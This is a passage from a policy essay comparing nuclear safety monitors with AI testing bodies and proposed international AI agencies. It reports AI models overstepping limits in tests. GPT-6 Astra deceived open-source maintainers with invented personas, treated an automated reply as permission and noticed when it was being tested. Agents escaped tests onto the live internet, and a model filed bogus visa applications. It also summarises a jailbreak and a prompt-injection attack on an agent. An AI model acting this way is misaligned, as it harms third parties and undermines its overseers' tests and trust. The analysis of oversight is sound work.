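A technical device later did part of what civilian custody had been meant to do. The push for it came largely from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members toured NATO bases in Europe in late 1960. They found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft that were ready to take off within minutes. Officials maintained that the United States still had custody, because taking a weapon without permission would require force. Congressman Chet Holifield could almost accept this argument for an aircraft under guard on the ground, but not for one that had taken off.

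The committee's report to the President recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command. Engineers developed one, the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents a weapon from being armed or fired without the right combination. The people holding the weapon receive the combination only after someone with the necessary authority approves the weapon's use. An officer can therefore guard a bomb, maintain it and even load it on an aircraft without being able to set it off.

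In June 1962, Kennedy used the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to order such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported him in principle but worried that the government might fit the locks to every type of weapon before it had any experience with them. Less than a year later, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

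Locks succeeded where custody had failed because bombs could stay on the runway and opening a lock took far less time than fetching a capsule from another agency's store. The Atomic Energy Commission also kept a role, since Kennedy had told it to develop the locks.

Permissive action links, however, enforce a decision about use without monitoring anything, and they do not determine who makes that decision or whether anyone reviews it. Eisenhower had already given advance authority in 1956 to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, and no lock can prevent a president from delegating permission. The locks were also adopted unevenly, and for decades American missile submarine crews could physically launch their weapons without a code from shore.

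### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Commission developed a conflict of interest over civilian reactors while it was losing custody of the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. After a reorganization in 1961, the regulatory staff no longer reported to the manager who ran the Commission's development work, but the same five commissioners still oversaw both.

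By the early 1970s few outsiders believed that the two jobs were separate enough. In long public hearings on whether emergency systems would cool a reactor that had lost its water, some of the Commission's own experts questioned the safety rules it was defending. The division developing new reactors also oversaw much of the safety research.

Congress abolished the Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Act gave licensing and safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, development and weapons production to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The new regulator had its own staff, budget and legal powers from the start. The separation has lasted half a century, and undoing it would take another statute.

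The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, also controls the power plants it monitors. It inspects them and can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor. Congress had separated oversight from promotion but kept monitoring and licensing in one agency. Congress also left most of the weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority, so the department that made the bombs continued to judge the safety of its own factories.

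### An inspector that the operator may refuse

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, amid growing concern about safety at nuclear weapons plants. Its staff examine the sites where the Department of Energy and its contractors make and maintain nuclear weapons. The department's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law establishing the Board's purpose, which is to advise the Secretary of Energy in the role of "operator and regulator" of these facilities. The Secretary therefore runs the plants, sets their safety rules and decides what to do with the Board's advice.

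The Board can't close a plant. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary, which the department does not have to follow, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. But the Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, and if the Board stands by one that was rejected, the Secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

This power depends on what the Board's staff can see. In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which set new terms for dealing with the Board. It allowed officials to withhold documents produced in internal deliberations and left out many facilities that the department ranked as less hazardous. It also defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which would have taken the plants' workers out of the Board's remit. The Board objected and held public hearings. In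 the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress required that the Board have "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, and specified that its work covers employees and contractors. The department then revised its order.

The operator tried to set the limits of its own inspection but failed because the legislature sided with the monitor. The original statute had provided for access in more general terms, which gave the department's lawyers room to reinterpret it.

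The same act also contributed to the Board's difficulty in keeping a quorum. The Board should have five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and it needs three for a quorum. Members had often stayed on after their terms until a successor arrived. The 2020 act stopped this in most cases, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A member can still stay if that preserves a quorum, but this exception can't restore a quorum that has already been lost.

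The Board lost its quorum in October 2023, according to the dated list in DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and gained a third member the following year when Patricia Lee joined. It fell below three members again in January 2025, when former chair Joyce Connery retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Board still lacked a quorum when acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his term on 18 October 2025. His departure left Lee as the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

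The inspections continued. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the authority to require reports from the Department of Energy. Staff kept examining the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, the subject of a report to the department that October, as Shetty (2025) describes in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. But The Spokesman-Review, citing the audit office, warned that the Board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year would end in January 2026, after which a Board still short of members could offer only informal advice. The Secretary could reject formal recommendations, but had to do so publicly.

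Leaving the Board's seats empty was enough to bring this about, without anyone overruling the inspectors or barring them from a plant. The president who nominates the Board's members also appoints the Secretary whose plants they inspect. Governments can be late in paying an international inspectorate, but no single government can empty its governing board.

### Why accident investigators get a better hearing

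Like the nuclear board, the National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but they usually have an effect. It investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, determines their probable cause, and recommends changes. Other bodies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, write and enforce the rules. Congress first placed the board within the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in a 1974 law because investigators might have to criticise the department.

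The Board reports that recipients accept more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That figure is high, but it overstates the Board's success, because the Board itself judges whether a response is acceptable and can count a recommendation as a success even after a very long wait. For example, the Board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before a collision around 1970. Congress required them on major lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

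The transportation board has several advantages over the nuclear one. A plane crash is public and has identifiable victims, so an official who rejects the board's advice takes a personal risk if the same thing happens again. A weakness in a plutonium building may cause no accident for decades, and secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about it. The transportation board also addresses many recipients, including regulators, manufacturers, airlines and states, and one may act when another refuses. The nuclear board addresses only the Secretary of Energy. Finally, accident investigators normally begin work after the damage, when they are not blocking anything the operator urgently wants to do.

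This last difference also helps explain why both boards have outlived the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bomb. An operator can tolerate a monitor that only advises, because it can keep working while it considers the advice. The Commission's custodians stood between the armed forces and their weapons, and they became more of an obstacle as war got faster. A monitor without the power to halt is therefore more likely to survive within a single government, but it needs someone outside the operator's chain of command to defend its access and fill its seats. Congress restored the nuclear board's access in 2019, but it cannot appoint the board's members until a president nominates them.

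## Which AI bodies already test or monitor without deciding on use?

Several bodies already examine frontier AI models, but most have weaker access than the American nuclear safety board, which has a statutory right to Department of Energy documents. The British and American government testers see a new model only if its developer agrees, and the developer normally decides whether to release it. The same is true of private evaluators. The EU is the exception, since its AI Office can demand access to a model and make a company withdraw it.

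### The British testers

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, inside the department responsible for technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers over AI companies, so it can't force them to share a model or delay a release.

Companies supply AISI with models before release, including versions that customers never get, such as ones without the filters that block hacking requests. AISI can therefore measure what a model is capable of, not only what a paying user could extract from it. According to its own list of publications, AISI has also tested the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their models. It needs nobody's consent to test open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

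AISI publishes many of its findings but has been cautious about going beyond measurement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that AISI took care not to present its first report on trends in frontier AI, launched in December 2025, as a set of policy recommendations. By October 2026, AISI was publishing its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, which comes close to making recommendations.

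### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company itself had judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it also chose the safeguards. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also described Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48 per cent of the time.

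Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes AISI tests whose results pointed the other way. Researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. Other AI models simulated the response to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, or about 12 per cent, Astra targeted open-source software projects unrelated to its task. It invented people to deceive the developers, or made honest contributions first so that the developers would trust it when it offered malicious code. When the researchers explicitly prohibited internet access, Astra targeted such projects in only 2 of 500 runs.

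OpenAI published these figures in the system card, the technical document released with the model, but left them out of the launch announcement.

AISI published a further evaluation on 28 September. Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. The two evaluations counted different things, so the higher figure does not mean the model had become worse.

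It is unclear when OpenAI received the second set of results. Help Net Security reports that AISI tested the model before its public release, but Gooding says follow-up experiments were still under way after the launch. OpenAI may therefore have decided to release the model before it had all the evidence.

The results also have a serious limitation, which AISI acknowledged. Astra often detected signs that its surroundings were simulated and may have behaved differently because of them. AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks. A reasonable regulator might have allowed the release for these reasons. But OpenAI did not have to persuade a regulator, and its announcement reported only the test in which Astra did well.

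AISI's findings can still be useful after a release as a warning to people who may have to defend themselves. Later in 2026, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. AISI had expected that no model released that year would be able to break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, but the results came out two weeks after the release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out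 of date.

### A tester is briefly an operator

Unlike an IAEA inspector, who can count fuel rods without running the reactor, AISI has to run a model to find out what it does, so during a test it is an operator as well as a monitor.

In July 2026, AI agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI hacking exercise that used several models, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI disclosed the incident itself, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

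AISI's case for being trusted with unguarded models depends on containing them better than the companies do. In July, OpenAI's agents also escaped from one of the company's own tests and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How Washington interrupted British access

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said that the US would test first "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

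Before the story broke on 24 September, Anthropic launched a new model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI's decision to let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release suggests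 that the arrangement resumed for at least one company.

His caution was justified, since the reversal allows American companies to share their models but does not require them to. The US government had interrupted the testing without a law or a formal order. AISI's access depended on goodwill, and the companies had more reason to please their own government than the British one. Congress had protected the nuclear safety board from similar pressure by writing its access into law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by selling it elsewhere first.

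### The American Center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It works with developers under voluntary agreements and signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It tests models mainly for abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking and knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

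OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 example in which the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked their use. CAISI's staff then combined them with a trick that feeds hidden instructions to the AI agent, and about half of their attempts succeeded. A real attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

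Such testing serves the company as much as the public. CAISI was finding faults that OpenAI wanted to fix, so the two had little to disagree about. They would disagree more if CAISI concluded that OpenAI should not release a profitable model at all, and the agreements give CAISI no power to prevent the release.

### The June suspension

In 2026 another part of the American government stopped two models within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent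 the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the matter, and the government has not published its own evidence.

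On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and four days later it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the decision followed a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds like licensing. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

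No public evidence shows that CAISI's tests played a part in any of this. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a method that defeated them broadly. It did not name the American office involved, though CAISI is the obvious candidate. If the company's account is right, a separate tip prompted the order, not the results of the official testing. CAISI may have helped with the analysis that followed, since it belongs to the department that carried out the review.

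The Commerce Department therefore contains both a tester that cannot block a release and an export-control office that can. This resembles the split between monitor and deciding body, except that outsiders cannot tell whether the tester's findings inform the office's decisions. A deciding body that acts on unpublished evidence loses much of the benefit of having a monitor, because neither the developer nor the public can check the decision against the findings. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

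### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. The name follows his instruction that federal officials say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff.

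The Force coordinates federal policy on AI and does not test models. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It will also review how federal agencies learn about AI breaches and failures, and how they could respond under their existing powers.

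The Force took up incident reporting within days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the others in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day the Force declared that AI companies must report and repair security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It warned that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs (TRT Haber, *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*), but it did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement.

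It is not even clear that a duty to report exists. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", but he still spoke of reporting as something the Force had to work out. MeriTalk (2026) describes mandatory reporting as a requirement the Force was considering. Clayton also said that the Force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That unit will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might exploit American AI, rather than check developers.

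A company might obey the Force anyway out of general fear of the government, having seen in June what a letter from the Commerce Department can do. But that fear gives a developer little guidance on what to report or how soon. Incident reports are also inherently limited as a form of monitoring, because the government learns only what the company has noticed and chosen to pass on. The first of the visa applications was about five months old when Anthropic told the State Department about it.

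California has a more definite rule in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. But the Act defines these incidents narrowly, mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a batch of bogus visa applications would probably not count.

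### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It does not depend on invitations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the Act's enforcement powers, and it can take these steps:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If these do not settle the matter, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
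3. It can require the developer to comply with the rules or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can decide to release a model without the European Commission's permission, but the Commission can later reverse that decision. The AI Office is more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than like AISI, because it both examines the product and helps decide whether it can be used.

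The Act does separate monitoring from decisions about use on a small scale. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. The panel cannot impose restrictions, so its members can issue an alert without having to defend the economic consequences of a recall, which the Commission will have to weigh.

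The drawback of the European arrangement is that developers have more reason to be guarded with an examiner that can fine them. AISI and CAISI offer free help in finding flaws, and companies have shown them systems that no law required them to show. But when Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, AISI could do nothing about it. The AI Office could have sent a formal request, backed by a possible fine, if the model had been on the European market.

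### Private evaluators and auditors

Developers also invite private firms to test their models. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, though neither solved any in the hardest category. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and credits it for the depth of the evaluation. The thanks may be deserved, but they also show that the developer decides how deep an evaluation goes.

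Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. Roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the model's samples included a statement that it might be undergoing a test. According to Gooding, Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it had seen was not substantial evidence either way about the model's real tendencies. This caveat was useful because a company could otherwise have cited the low rate as evidence that the model was safe. Apollo could report its conclusion but could not require a longer test.

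Evaluators based inside a company could learn more than those who visit for three days. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such "embedded" outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These are promises by the companies, which can still decide where the evaluators may go and what they may publish.

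Later that month, six technology companies made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems operate as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Accord sets no legally enforceable limits, and the companies can in effect choose their own auditors and supervisory bodies, as 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026) points out.

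Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors check the accounts against standards that the companies did not write. An auditor under the Accord mainly compares a system with its designers' intentions. If the designers intended something reckless and the system does it, the auditor could find nothing wrong.

State law could supply the missing standard. California's Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, even if none did. The Act does not require an outside audit. Illinois law includes audit provisions, which give the auditor's role a legal basis that does not depend on a pledge.

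### Which of them monitor compute?

None of these bodies counts AI chips or checks what a data centre is doing. The AI Office comes closest, because a developer must notify the Commission when a model's training passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and must document how much computation the training took. The Office can question those figures, but it has no register of chips or meters in data centres. California uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers its Act covers, but does not ask them for ongoing reports of their compute.

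AISI found that the measured ability of AI agents changes when evaluators let them use more compute. A test with limited compute therefore shows the least a model can do, and a developer with a hundred times as much may get considerably more from it. AISI can't estimate how much more without knowing how much compute the developer has and how much of it runs the model. Some of the agencies researchers have proposed would collect that information.

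| Body | Legal basis | What it sees | What it may conclude | Who decides on release | Monitors compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Government body; voluntary agreements | Models before release, some without safeguards; open-weight models | What a model can do and how it behaves | The developer | No |
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department office; voluntary agreements | Models and products that developers share; open-weight models | Capabilities and security flaws | The developer, unless the Commerce Department intervenes | No |
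| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential announcement | Incidents that companies report | Recommendations to the President | The developer, unless the Commerce Department intervenes | No |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Documents, models and source code, on demand | Whether a developer complies and a model poses systemic risk | The developer first; the Commission can restrict or withdraw | Only training compute, as developers declare it |
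| Office of Emergency Services (California) | State law | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Anonymised annual summaries of incidents | The developer | No |
| Private and embedded evaluators | Contracts and pledges | Whatever the developer allows | Test results, within agreed terms | The developer | No |
| Accord auditors (US) | Voluntary accord | Whatever the developer allows | Whether systems work as their designers intended | The developer | No |

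## What new AI monitoring agencies have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several agencies to monitor AI. The proposals differ widely in what the agency would monitor, what it could decide, who would enforce the rules and who would operate the AI.

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. We can compare the proposed agencies by asking who would learn of the plan, who could refuse it, and who would run the finished model.

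### A register of incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Its mandate would be the narrowest of the proposed agencies. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set containment standards for the industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and under independent oversight.

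The American company could start its training run without consulting this body and would run the model itself. The company would have to contain the model properly and report any serious escape. The scientists expect governments to work out a formal regime later, so who would enforce the standards is still undecided.

Such a body would resemble the US National Transportation Safety Board. If the new body also accepted reports from victims, its registry could include some incidents that developers miss.

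Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, the case for containment standards is stronger, because standards can correct bad engineering.

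### Certifying the regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would mainly check governments, leaving them to check companies. It would develop minimum safety standards with national regulators, then certify each country that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering already have similar arrangements. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international aviation standards, and can bar airlines from countries that don't from operating in the United States.

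Under this plan, the American company would apply to an American regulator. The plan suggests 10^24 FLOP as a possible threshold for licensing a model, and the company's run is a hundred times larger. The company would also need a licence for itself, and its data centre would need another if it held more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training, the company would have to describe its data, methods and hardware. The regulator could refuse the model licence. If it granted the licence, the company would later have to operate the model under the regulator's rules on access and security.

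The international organisation might never hear of this run, because its task would be to judge whether the American regulator did its job. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because foreign inspectors in a leading laboratory could learn its techniques and pass them on. The organisation would inspect companies directly only at a government's request, for instance in a small country that could not afford a capable regulator. It would also have the option of keeping a register of AI chips.

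Other countries would enforce the standards by refusing to import products that depend on AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country chips. Governments often fail to punish violators because each would rather leave the burden to another. The stronger version of the plan would therefore require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, so that avoiding punishing a violator would take political effort. Trager and colleagues concede that the scheme could collapse if one or two large markets left.

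Monitoring stays mostly separate from control here, because national regulators make the decisions and companies run the AI systems. The stronger version makes the two slightly less separate, because if a country automatically loses its markets when it loses its certificate, whoever withdraws the certificate in effect imposes the penalty. That penalty would also be enormous for a single bad decision by one regulator, and an organisation with no milder sanction might hesitate to use it against the United States. The international body on money laundering puts countries with weak controls on "grey" and "black" lists, and a grey list for AI would give the organisation a milder first step.

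The plan excludes AI that a state builds under its own authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and hope that civilian rules will first show what works. Until then, the Pentagon could start the same 10^26 FLOP training run without a licence, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections of American warheads.

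### An inspectorate that also promotes AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and promote AI research and access to AI's benefits. The agency would begin by comparing companies' practices with their published safety policies. It would then check chips remotely and eventually run trial inspections of the largest data centres, where inspectors might examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

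The American company would notify the US government before training a model and submit a risk assessment. It might eventually need the government's approval to start the training run and separate approval to release the model. The agency would check that the company and its regulator were following the common standards, but it could not forbid the run, and the company would operate the model.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's rules. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that broke them. A register to track these chips could start with reports from only six companies. Belfield argues that a cut-off would soon hurt because chips go out of date too fast for anyone to stockpile them for long. But the threat of a cut-off would work much better against the United Arab Emirates than against the United States, which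 leads the current export controls and whose firms design many of the chips.

Belfield also thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. Such an agency could reassure Britain about an American training run, but it would not reassure China or tell the US government what Chinese companies were doing.

One objection is that Belfield's agency would both promote AI and inspect it, a combination that damaged confidence in the US Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA's record partly answers this objection, because it has done both since 1957 and its help gives poorer countries a reason to join. The IAEA also does not license the reactors it promotes. Belfield's agency would not license training runs either, as long as national regulators kept the power to approve them.

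Two other parts of the plan could weaken that separation. The first is a set of locks that engineers might build into future chips. One lock would let a large training run begin only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. The plan does not give the agency an approval key, but any monitor that held one could prevent a run from starting.

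The second is a proposal for the United States, its allies and leading companies to build frontier AI together in a public-private partnership, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects. The American company might then take part in the partnership's run instead of starting its own. Belfield rates this arrangement above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The partnership and the agency would be separate institutions, but largely the same governments would back both, so inspectors would have to criticise a project on which their own governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

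Critics have said that an "IAEA for AI" rests on a false analogy, because governments agreed about the nuclear danger but not about the danger from AI, and because software is intangible. Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence of danger, and that training is a physical process even if the resulting model is intangible. According to the forecast Belfield uses, the largest training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Belfield admits that the case for such an agency would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less hardware or to spread the work over many sites.

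### A commission beside a laboratory

Some plans would give the most dangerous research to an international laboratory and have a different body watch for violations. *A Narrow Path* proposes a laboratory of this kind and a separate oversight commission. In its first phase, national measures should keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. International institutions would follow in the second phase.

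The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* also combines a compliance commission with a joint safety laboratory, modelled on the European particle-physics centre CERN. It adds international limits on training compute, which would fall over time to account for improvements in algorithms. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* separates the jobs most thoroughly. A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor them, a laboratory would do joint research, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

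The convention would also sort AI into levels of risk, and the rules for the 10^26 FLOP run would depend on its level. At the higher-risk level, the American company could run the model itself once it had a licence. At the "very high-risk" level, only the joint laboratory could develop and run it. At the most extreme level, nobody could until adequate safety measures existed. In return, the company might get online access to models that stay within safe limits, since the open letter proposes giving outsiders such access.

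If the most dangerous work were lawful at only one site, monitoring would be simpler, because an equally large project anywhere else would be a "red light" of the kind the consultants of 1946 wanted for uranium mines. Working in the site's laboratory could also keep the monitor's staff up to date, provided that people could move between the laboratory and the monitor without the monitor becoming a branch of the laboratory.

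The laboratory would, however, hold the most capable systems in the world, and its inspectors would answer to the governments that funded it. The monitor would not be independent if one council appointed both directors and set both budgets, even if the two bodies had separate names and buildings. The American nuclear safety board has a similar weakness, and it lost its quorum. An international laboratory's monitor would need separate funding and appointments to be independent of the laboratory.

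### An agency to police a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has proposed the broadest mandate, in two versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, contains full treaty articles and names the monitor the International Superintelligence Agency. Both versions would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

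The American company's run is a hundred times over the limit, so its own government would have to forbid it. The draft treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but only if the agency's head judges the activity safe and two thirds of its Executive Council agree. A general-purpose commercial model would have little chance of an exemption. The company could keep running its existing models on chips that the agency monitored.

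To make the ban hard to evade, the agency would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where the range that requires approval begins, two years to reach the banned range at 10^24, and 200 years to reach 10^26. A violator with one cluster just small enough to stay off the register could therefore train a modest model without permission, but would need years to train a large one.

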